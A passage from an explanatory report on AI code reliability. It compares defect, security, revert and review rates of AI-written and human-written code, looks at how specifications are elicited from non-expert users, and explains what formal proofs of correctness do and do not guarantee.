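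The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the design with later ones. The closest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its criteria for acceptable changes. On the hardest part, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 13.4% of the time, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a summary from another vendor. Because those tasks were picked for difficulty, the score can't be compared with METR's results to measure progress.

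METR's design could be adapted to whole programs. A judge would give the same descriptions to AI and to contractors, let both ask the same number of questions, and allow each two rounds of corrections. Reviewers would then get all the programs in random order, with a few repeated to measure the reviewers' consistency. If contractors deliver a good program 95% of the time and AI 80% of the time, the judge would need about 75 programs from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $10,000 each, the contractors' programs alone would cost $750,000.

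### Half a million pairs of functions

Automatic checks take much less human time than review by maintainers, so researchers can apply them to far more code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, collected 507,044 human-written functions (short pieces of code that each do one job) from almost 17,000 open-source projects. Three AI models then wrote a version of each function from its description and opening line. Static analysers checked every version. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

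| Writer | Any defect, Python | Any defect, Java | Security, Python | Security, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39% | 35% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Qwen ranks worst of the four on defects in Python but best in Java. Human-written code is the most secure in both languages, though only barely more secure than Qwen's in Python.

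Few of these warnings are bugs by any of the standards discussed earlier. Almost half of the 429,000 defect warnings about human-written Python come from one rule against using parts of a program that its programmers have marked as internal. Programmers often break it on purpose. Without that rule, the human total drops to about 227,000, compared with 178,000 for ChatGPT and 469,000 for Qwen. Many of the warnings about AI-written code are about inputs that a function accepts and never uses, which is untidy but often harmless.

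The conditions were also unequal. The models were given a description averaging about 26 words or symbols, with nothing of the surrounding project, and they couldn't run or revise their code. The human authors knew their projects, and other people may have been correcting the functions for years. But the humans also had to handle the complications of a real program, and complicated code triggers more warnings. The models are also old, and the ChatGPT version dates from April 2023.

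*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extends the same team's study to the language C, bringing the total to 787,562 functions. C makes programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes there cause many of the worst security holes. In C the security result reversed, and people's code had more of the severe warnings. Improta and colleagues also found that AI-written functions were about half as long as human ones. So if Qwen's Python functions draw security warnings about as often as people's, as in the table, they draw about twice as many per line.

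Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on 600 of the tasks to see whether newer models avoid these problems. Its code triggered defect warnings on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about one third. These rates don't apply to ordinary code, since the 600 tasks came from a set selected for producing warnings.

### Changes to real projects

Other researchers have followed what happens to AI-written code after it enters a real project. Most of them use AIDev, a public collection of changes that coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin and Claude Code have submitted to open-source projects. They compare these with human-written changes to the same projects.

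Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched the 30 days after each accepted change for a fix to the same files, then had an AI judge decide whether the fix corrected that change. Manual checks showed that the judge was right about 90% of the fixes it identified. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted how often projects undid a change within 90 days and searched the added code for signs of security problems, such as passwords written into the program. *Merged, Not Measured* includes acceptance rates for all changes submitted to five projects in the first half of 2025.

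| Measure | AI agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 41% | 80% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Accepted by someone other than the writer | 39% | 35% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Needed a repair within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Undone within 90 days, Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Undone within 90 days, Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Showed a sign of a security problem | 2.9% | 4.6% | Kraishan |

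The first two rows describe the same changes. People's acceptance rate was nearly twice as high as agents', but people had approved more than half of their own accepted changes themselves, which agents can rarely do. When another person had formally approved a change, projects accepted 95% of agents' changes and 96% of people's. Someone could use these five projects to argue that AI code is far worse than human code, slightly better, or equally good.

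The repair figures are the clearest evidence against the agents. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a human's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Still, more than 96% of changes in both groups needed no such repair within the month.

Kraishan's figures for undone changes are less direct because he searched the history of each change's most-edited file for messages about undoing something. He may therefore have counted cases where the project undid a different change to that file. The gap between Codex and Devin is wider than the gap between either of them and people, so a buyer would learn little from an average over "AI code". Codex may also have received easier tasks, since users choose which tasks to give each agent.

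Some studies track how long each line of code goes unchanged, on the assumption that bad code is changed sooner. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether they measured lines or whole changes and what they treated as a modification. Code from agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every analysis.

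For Devin, which works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, they found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. Lines in the same project tend to change together, and when the researchers accounted for this, they found the difference in only 3 of the 22. They found it in none when they compared code only within the same project. They also applied the methods of five published studies, including those of Takerngsaksiri and Kraishan, to their own data, and in each case altering a single choice changed the result.

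*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that lines of code written by AI agents last about as long as lines written by people, but are more often changed to fix a defect. Rahman and colleagues found the same survival result in their data, but whether agents' code needed more defect fixes depended on how they classified the reason for each change. Classifications based on keywords in the programmer's message agreed poorly with those of human readers, while classifications by AI agreed with the readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

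A figure for AI-written code can't show how it compares with human-written code unless there is a human baseline. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2026) ran static analysers just before and just after AI-written changes in more than 6,000 projects, and found that 22.7% of the problems the AI had introduced were still in the latest version. People also leave warnings unfixed, and that figure doesn't show whether they leave a larger or smaller share.

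### A company that doubled its output

Tracking a single company over time offers a steadier comparison than public projects, which attract all kinds of contributors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer asked programmers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

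If AI had made the code much worse, the company would probably have rejected or undone more of it. The share of changes the company accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier work stayed flat or declined a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but write that they "cannot rule out quality costs".

As output grew, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A stable acceptance rate is weaker evidence of code quality if reviewers have become more lenient or are themselves AI. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level was associated with 1.8 times as many changes per developer overall and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Without the company's list of reported problems, they couldn't tell whether the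 extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Their measures also leave out failures that customers experienced and faults that nobody had noticed by April 2026.

### Whether matching people is enough

People who consider Marcus's literal wording unfair can point out that good commercial teams almost never deliver 10,000 lines without a fault, so failing that test doesn't show how AI compares with people. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, which suggests that even experts judge code inconsistently. If the question is whether AI can replace a programmer, its work should be compared with what the programmer would have delivered, and on some measures agents already meet that standard. Projects undid Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and He's company doubled its output without undoing a larger share of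 it.

The opposing argument is that AI can leave as many faults per line as people do and still cause more harm, partly because its mistakes are different. Improta and colleagues found that human code has more of the flaws typical of projects that people have changed for years, while AI code has more simple, repetitive flaws and, in Python and Java, more severe security flaws. Reviewers and checking tools have had decades to adapt to human mistakes and may overlook unfamiliar ones. The evidence on security is mixed, though. Human code did worse on security in C, and in Kraishan's data 0.9% of agents' changes contained what looked like a password or key, compared with 2.2% of people's. These results may conflict because Kraishan studied newer agents, whose users chose the tasks and could correct the results, while Improta and colleagues studied unreviewed output from older models.

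A second concern is that an AI model can repeat the same mistake in many programs. Suppose 1,000 tool-hire shops each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has a 1% chance of making the clock mistake. About ten shops will overcharge their customers on the night the clocks go back. Suppose instead that all 1,000 shops use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that it misunderstands clock changes and makes the mistake every time. The average is still ten shops, but there is a 99% chance that none overcharge and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do on the same night. Real models fall between these two cases because their output varies from run to run. Shared mistakes also affect security, since an attacker who found a hole in one program could try it on the others.

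Human-written programs share faults too. Several of Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without consulting each other, and FreeBSD's developers copied a flaw from someone else's program. Programmers also reuse the same libraries, so one person's fault can reach millions of machines. The studies above show that AI-written functions resemble each other in style, but not that they share faults more often than human-written ones do. An evaluator could measure this by running many AI versions and many human versions of one program on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson did with their students' versions, and counting how often versions in each group fail on the same input.

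The best-supported concern is that code is being produced faster than people can review it. At He's company the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of it. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. For the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. If the analysis covers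 only projects that were active throughout, it fell to 40%.

However, AI-written changes sometimes get about as much human review as human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared the two within the same projects and found that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. AI tools alone reviewed many of the remaining changes in both groups.

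These objections matter for different decisions. The speed argument is no reason to mark down the tool-hire program, which has the same number of faults however much code AI writes elsewhere. Shared mistakes do matter when judging whether AI writes such programs "reliably", because they make repeated trials less informative. For a company that adopts AI, volume matters most. A team that releases 100,000 lines a year with 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines gives its users 50 new faults a year. If AI doubles the team's output at the same fault density, users get 100. To keep the number at 50, the AI's code would need half as many faults per line as the team's own.

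## Turning a user's need into a specification

The comparisons so far took the program's description as given. But a program can match its description exactly and still fail the person who asked for it, because the description is incomplete or wrong. Testing the code against that description won't reveal the problem.

### From need to program

Suppose the tool-hire manager never wants to promise a customer a tool she can't hand over. Her staff spend an hour cleaning and safety-checking every returned tool, but they have done this for so long that she doesn't think to mention it. She tells the AI system not to let anyone book a tool that is already out. The system writes a rule to refuse any booking that overlaps another booking for the same tool. It then builds a program that applies the rule to new bookings, but not when a customer changes the dates of an existing booking.

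| Step | What was lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From need to words | The hour for the safety check | A saw comes back at nine and the program promises it to someone else at nine |
| From words to specification | Tools that customers keep too long | The program promises a drill that is still on a building site |
| From specification to program | Changes of date | Two customers hold bookings for the same ladder |

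*Verification* checks whether a program does what its specification requires, while *validation* checks whether the specification describes what the users need. Verification can catch only the double-booked ladder. The missing safety check and the late returns are *specification mismatches*, places where the specification differs from what the users need, so the program could pass every test based on the specification and still have both problems. To find them, someone has to ask the manager the right question or spend a morning at her counter.

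### Serious failures that began in the requirements

Even expert customers leave out requirements that matter. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that testers found in the software of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to a 2017 blog summary of the paper, she classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The most common sources of these errors were differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work, and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft.

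Testers found these errors while checking the assembled system, before it went into use. Programmers would normally have removed many simple coding mistakes by then, so the sample probably overstates the share of all errors that begin in the requirements. It is better evidence of which errors remain late in development.

Software that had worked well on Ariane 4 caused the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

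Part of that unit's software aligns the sensors before launch and does nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

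Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16 bits the program allowed for it. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, and it did. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

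The engineers had identified seven numbers that might grow too large and protected the program against four of them. They believed the other three would stay small enough, so they left them unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. The value that caused this error did stay small enough on Ariane 4's flight path. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it.

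The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors", and noted that the supplier was following instructions when it made the unit shut down. Someone checking the software against only the written specification could easily have passed it. The board recommended that specifications and test requirements include the flight path.

### What a non-expert user can supply

Marcus's prediction covers programs that come from conversations with "a non-expert user". Such a user can't write anything like the 40,000-page specification for the Space Shuttle's software, and may not know which details a programmer needs. The AI system has to fill the gaps by guessing, asking questions or showing the user an early version.

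*ClarEval* (2026) imitates such users by rewording programming tasks in everyday language. For example, it changes an instruction to sort a list by a field called "id" to one to "organize" the list by that field, which could also mean grouping matching items. Even requests that sound precise can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A language model typically uses the first interpretation.

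Guessing is fine when the user wants what most people want, such as invoices that add up. It works badly when the manager's shop differs from others, because she never sees the guess. Asking her avoids this if the system thinks of the question and puts it in her terms. For example, asking "Do your tools need any time between hires?" would have revealed the safety check.

A user who is shown a prototype can object to what she sees. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) tests this approach with requests as vague as a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. The coding agent doesn't see the detailed requirements. It builds a first version, then revises it in response to a simulated user's comments. But a prototype reveals problems only in the situations that someone tries. A manager who tests her booking screen in April, for example, is unlikely to try booking a drill for the night in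 October when the clocks go back.

### Whether coding models ask the right questions

Getting AI to know when to ask the user for clarification is a critical problem, according to MIT researcher Alex Gu in the university's *Can AI really code?* (2025). *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes encouraging results from an experiment on smaller tasks. Most models did poorly on incomplete requests when they asked nothing, but when they asked questions, they did nearly as well as they had with full information. However, *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most such studies use single functions or repairs to existing programs, where a missing detail has a local effect. In a new program, a missing detail can affect the whole design.

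*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on writing new programs, using tasks adapted from 100 jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The model gets an incomplete request and some starting files, and can ask a client any number of questions. Another AI model plays the client and answers from the complete requirements. The coding model then writes the program without further help, and succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test.

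The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 of the 100 tasks. Li and colleagues also gave two cheaper models the same tasks with no chance to ask questions, and again with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The models clearly did better when they asked questions, but they stopped asking too soon. When they chose to start coding, they had fully uncovered, on average, between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements, excluding unusually short and long conversations. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions but only 25 with the complete requirements, so missing information accounts for about half of its failures. The very low scores without questions probably overstate the value of asking, because the hidden tests depend on details that a real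 client might leave to the programmer, such as how to start the program and what form its output takes.

Li and colleagues measured understanding separately from coding. They saved the conversation when the questions ended and started two independent runs from it. In one, the model wrote the program. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted, 512 across all the tasks. Keeping the runs separate prevented the questions in the second from giving the model hints for the first.

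For 6% to 8% of requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the code failed the tests. Luna, for example, correctly explained that a program should report an error when it receives malformed data. But its code first converted the data into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error. Each model also gave wrong answers for 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

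The two cheaper models did much worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote code. Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements. The results suggest that settling the specification before coding works better, at least for these two models.

The simulated client was more helpful than most real ones. It could consult complete requirements, and another AI checked its replies before the coding model saw them. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those 561 were wrong. The tool-hire manager has no complete list of requirements, and nobody would check her answers. Li and colleagues also told the models to ask about important details, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would notice a gap without that instruction.

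Asking too many questions may make the user lose patience or answer carelessly. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to choose which questions to ask. The system writes programs that assume different answers to a possible question, runs them, and uses differences in their behaviour to decide whether the question is worth asking. On a benchmark of programming problems with missing details, this method identified more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands with the same underlying model. It can't help with a question the system never generates. For example, if nothing suggests that tools need a safety check, the system won't write one program with the check and one without it.

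### Turning intent into checkable conditions

Even a well-informed system can misunderstand an answer, so some researchers try to turn the user's intent into conditions a computer can check. Lahiri calls this *intent formalization*. The simplest conditions are tests. A *postcondition* is more general, because it must hold whenever the code finishes, whatever the input. For the stricter reading of "remove duplicates", the postcondition is that the result contains exactly the numbers that appear once in the original list. More elaborate conditions can support a mathematical proof.

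AI models can write useful postconditions from ordinary descriptions. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested this on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Postconditions written from the descriptions alone caught 64 of the bugs, which Lahiri puts at one in eight.

The conditions can be wrong too, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say whether they are right. He proposes testing them on examples before anyone writes the program. Good conditions should accept the correct output for each example and reject altered versions of it. Expert reviewers had rated as strong one AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share, but it required only that the result have no repeats and that everything in it appear in both lists. A program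 that always returned an empty list would have met this specification, and could even have been formally proved to meet it.

A non-programmer who can't review conditions like these can still judge an example. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that relies on this. An AI model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the system runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user says whether the test's output is right, and the system discards the programs that conflict with her answer. For the tool-hire shop, the question might be, "A drill at £40 a day goes out at nine on Saturday and comes back at nine on Sunday, after the clocks go back. Is the charge £80?", and the manager would immediately say no.

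In a trial, 15 programmers tried to find the one correct program among five. An AI model had written the four faulty ones. The programmers judged correctly 40% of the time when they saw only the programs, and 84% when they first approved or rejected two tests. When they had to supply the tests' outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than 40%. One test asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3.

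People may therefore find it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one, which would help a non-expert user. But Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might also have accepted 3 if the system had suggested it. Such a mistake would make the system discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the method on short Python functions with a simulated user who never makes mistakes. Within five questions, the share of functions for which the first suggestion was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models. This is an upper estimate for real users, who make mistakes.

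The method also depends on the candidate programs disagreeing. If all of them treat every day as 24 hours long, no test will separate them and the manager will never see the question about the clocks. Lahiri adds that writing many candidates takes a lot of computation when programs are large, and that most results on intent formalization so far come from small, self-contained functions.

### A specification written before the code

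*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents write better programs when they first write a specification. It used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an existing command-line program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In SpecFirst, one agent tries the program on many inputs and describes its behaviour under six headings, including error messages and unusual cases. A second agent then uses the description to write a new version.

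With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average share of hidden tests passed rose from 59% to 65%, and the number of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 3 to 13 out of 200. Three other models also improved, by between 3 and 7 percentage points. One failure shows how a specification can help. An agent working without one to recreate a text-template program read the full list of the program's functions early on, then never mentioned six groups of them again. Its version lacked those functions and failed 126 tests as a result.

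SpecFirst more than doubled the cost with GPT-5.5, from $2.54 to $5.85 per program. Chen and colleagues argue that a bigger budget wouldn't have helped agents working without a specification, because they always stopped before reaching their limit. But spending the same money on a second attempt, or on more testing, might have helped as much.

They also sorted 50 failed tests by hand to find where each failure began.

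| Origin of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The specification left the behaviour out | 10% |
| The specification was wrong | 4% |
| The specification was too imprecise | 26% |
| The specification was right but the code was wrong | 52% |
| The test environment | 8% |

With only 50 cases, the true share of coding faults could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Still, specification problems caused a large minority of the failures, even though the agent could check any behaviour by running the original program. Working from what the tool-hire manager says is much harder, because she forgets things, contradicts herself and changes her mind.

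### A procedure for disputed behaviour

A judge can sort failures in a similar way, but has to prepare before anyone sees the program. The judge should freeze a dated copy of the specification when the system stops asking questions, or on delivery if it keeps asking until then. The copy should include the original description, a log of every question and answer, and any examples or prototypes the user approved. Each failure then falls into one of three classes.

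- A **coding fault** is behaviour that contradicts the frozen record, when the record correctly states what the user needed.
- A **specification gap** is a failure to meet a need that already existed at the freeze, where the record is silent, vague or wrong.
- A **changed need** arose after the freeze.

| Failure in the tool-hire program | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a date double-books a ladder | The record forbids overlapping bookings | Coding fault |
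| The program allows no time for safety checks | The staff already did them, but the record doesn't mention them | Specification gap |
| A customer pays for two days when the clocks go back | The record says to charge for each 24 hours or part of 24 hours | Specification gap |
| The program can't apply a discount for builders | The manager introduced the discount a month after delivery | Changed need |

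If the log shows that the manager mentioned the safety check in answer to a question, a program without that check has a coding fault rather than a gap in its specification. It can also be hard to tell an old need from a new one, since a manager may sincerely believe she always wanted something she thought of last week. Price lists, paper forms and emails from before the freeze are better evidence than her memory.

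Changed needs shouldn't count as bugs, because no programmer could have met them at delivery. But a need that comes up late may have existed from the start. Lutz and Mikulski observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that spacecraft engineers keep discovering requirements after deployment. In the real conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. So a judge who freezes the specification early should expect it to have more gaps.

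### Who should bear the blame for a gap

The score can change substantially depending on who is responsible for establishing the requirements. Luna scores 75% in SWE-Clar if the client has to supply every requirement, but 49% if the model has to find them out. In the tool-hire example, blaming the manager for the clock rule would cut the AI's count from six faults to five and remove the only severe one.

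One can argue that users are responsible for gaps in a specification, since a developer cannot build what nobody has mentioned. The Ariane supplier made its unit shut down because the specification required it, and the customer knew the new rocket's flight path. But excluding all failures caused by gaps would reward an AI system for asking nothing. If it learned less about the user's need, fewer of its failures would contradict the recorded requirements and count as coding faults.

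Blaming the system for every gap would create the opposite incentive, to ask hundreds of questions about unlikely situations. It would also penalise the system for missing needs that no professional would have discovered, and would make the system look worse than a contractor unless the judge applied the same rule to both.

A fairer rule is to count a gap against the AI only if a competent professional would have found it. To avoid hindsight, the judge can ask several experienced programmers, before seeing any program, what questions they would have about the description. If most of them ask whether tools need time between hires, the missing safety check counts against the AI. If none asks about the clocks, that gap doesn't count, though the judge should still report it because customers paid too much.

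This rule suits the part of Marcus's sentence about a non-expert user, since finding out what such a user needs is part of the job. It suits a program written from a fixed description, with no chance to ask questions, less well. Marcus doesn't say who writes that description. If an expert does, the expert should bear more of the blame, and the system should be faulted mainly for coding errors and for guesses that no sensible programmer would make.

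The system may also write the specification itself and ask the user to approve it. If she signs 30 pages of technical rules, the blame shouldn't shift to her, because she can't judge what they leave out. Her answer to a concrete question, such as whether one night's hire should cost £80, is much better evidence of what she agreed to.

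## What a proof of correctness covers and what it leaves out

If a specification is written in logic, formal verification can prove that a program meets it on every possible input. For the tool-hire shop, it could prove that the program will never accept two overlapping bookings for the same tool, whatever staff enter and in whatever order. But programs with valid proofs have failed, because a proof covers only what the specification requires and relies on assumptions about everything else.

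### The parts of a proof

The specification usually includes a *precondition*, which states what must be true of the input, as well as a postcondition on the result. The proof has to show that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

Suppose a function sorts a list by setting the first item aside, sorting the rest, and then inserting the first item where it belongs. To prove that the result is always in order, it is enough to show that an empty list is in order and that inserting an item where it belongs keeps an ordered list in order. The result is then in order for a list of one item, therefore for a list of two, and so on for every length, so this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

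A program called a *proof checker* confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an AI system supplies most of the steps. Dafny and Verus leave many steps to an automatic solver.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) counts the specification as part of this base, along with the proof checker, the compiler (which translates code into machine instructions), the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. If any of these is wrong, the program can misbehave even though the checker accepted the proof.

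### Specifying a sort

The obvious specification for a sorting function is that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Each new requirement in the table rules out the bad function in the row above but still allows another.

| Requirement | Bad function that still satisfies everything so far |
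|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| It contains the same values as the input | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| Each value appears as often as in the input | Tries every arrangement until one is in order |
| The function finishes within a set number of steps | Uses far more memory than it needs |
| It stays within a memory limit | Reorders bookings that have the same date |

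If a sorting function's output must be in order and contain each value as often as the input does, a list of numbers has only one correct output. These requirements don't limit how long the function takes. A function that tried arrangements until it found the sorted one would meet them, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion a second it could need 77 years.

The last row is about *stability*, meaning tied items keep their original order. If the manager's bookings are alphabetical by customer and she sorts them by date, she will expect each day's customers to stay in that order.

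Some proofs establish only *partial correctness*, which means that any result the program returns is right. They don't show that the program finishes, so a program that runs forever and returns nothing still counts as partially correct.

The shop's rule against overlapping bookings has the same weakness as "the output must be in order", because a program can satisfy the rule by refusing every booking. The specification must also require the program to accept a booking whenever the tool is free.

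### Wrong or incomplete specifications

In 1969, the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program for breaking text into lines, with a proof that it was correct. The program had to break lines only where the text had a blank or a line break, fit as much as possible on each line, and never exceed a fixed line length. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart used it as an example in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They found seven errors, from minor to serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of a later paper by Bertrand Meyer.

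Goodenough and Gerhart blamed part of the trouble on the specification. For example, no program can follow Naur's rules when a word is longer than a line, because it may not split the word or let it run past the end of the line. The rules also don't specify how to handle two blanks in a row. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a more careful specification, and in 1985 Meyer found flaws in that one too.

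Not all seven errors came from the specification, and some were ordinary coding faults. One dropped the last word of the text unless a blank or a line break followed it. Naur wrote his proof for human readers, and no computer checked it. A proof checker would have caught that fault, provided the specification required every word to appear in the output.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with an automatic prover. One routine, part of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for FrodoKEM's smallest size but wrong for its larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so the prover accepted the code. The routine also passed the tests for the smallest size, which compare outputs with published correct answers, but failed those for the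 larger sizes. *The Prover Is the Judge* concludes that the human's main duty is to check the specification against the published standard.

### Wrong assumptions about the machine or the world

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct and tested it in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) reported that Bentley's version contained a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug and had been in use for about nine years when it broke someone's program.

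To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and halves the sum. Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, so they cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the search has narrowed to positions between 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion, the sum should be 2.7 billion, but it wraps round to about −1.6 billion. Half of that is not a position in the list, so the program stops with an error.

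Bentley's proof was sound for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The bug affects only lists of about a billion items or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. A similar mistake destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket, when a number became too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. Even Bloch's suggested fix for C needed correcting two years later, because the C standard didn't guarantee that it would work.

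A proof can also leave out an event that matters. Every protected Wi-Fi network uses a four-message exchange, the *handshake*, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005, and nobody found a weakness in it until 2017, when Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to break it.

When a device receives the third message, it installs the key and starts numbering its data packets from the beginning. The encryption is safe only if the device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. Because messages can get lost, the network resends the third message if it receives no reply. The device then reinstalls the key and restarts the numbering. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make packet numbers repeat and use the repetition to decrypt traffic.

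Vanhoef points out that the attack doesn't contradict the proofs. The proofs established that the key stays secret and that each side is who it claims to be, and both remain true during the attack. But they didn't model when a device installs the key. Windows and iOS weren't vulnerable to this form of the attack because they ignored repeats of the third message, which violated the standard. The 2005 proofs covered the handshake's design and not any program, but a program proved to follow the standard exactly would have been vulnerable.

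### Faults outside the verified code

The best comparison between verified and ordinary software comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the original program should. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, translates each with several compilers, and compares what the translated programs do.

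In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. When compiled with one version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, a function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255 returned true.

CompCert also mistranslated some programs, but the faults were in parts that its proof didn't cover. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the finding that all the other compilers had bugs in the *middle end*, the part of a compiler that rewrites programs to make them faster, while none were found in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

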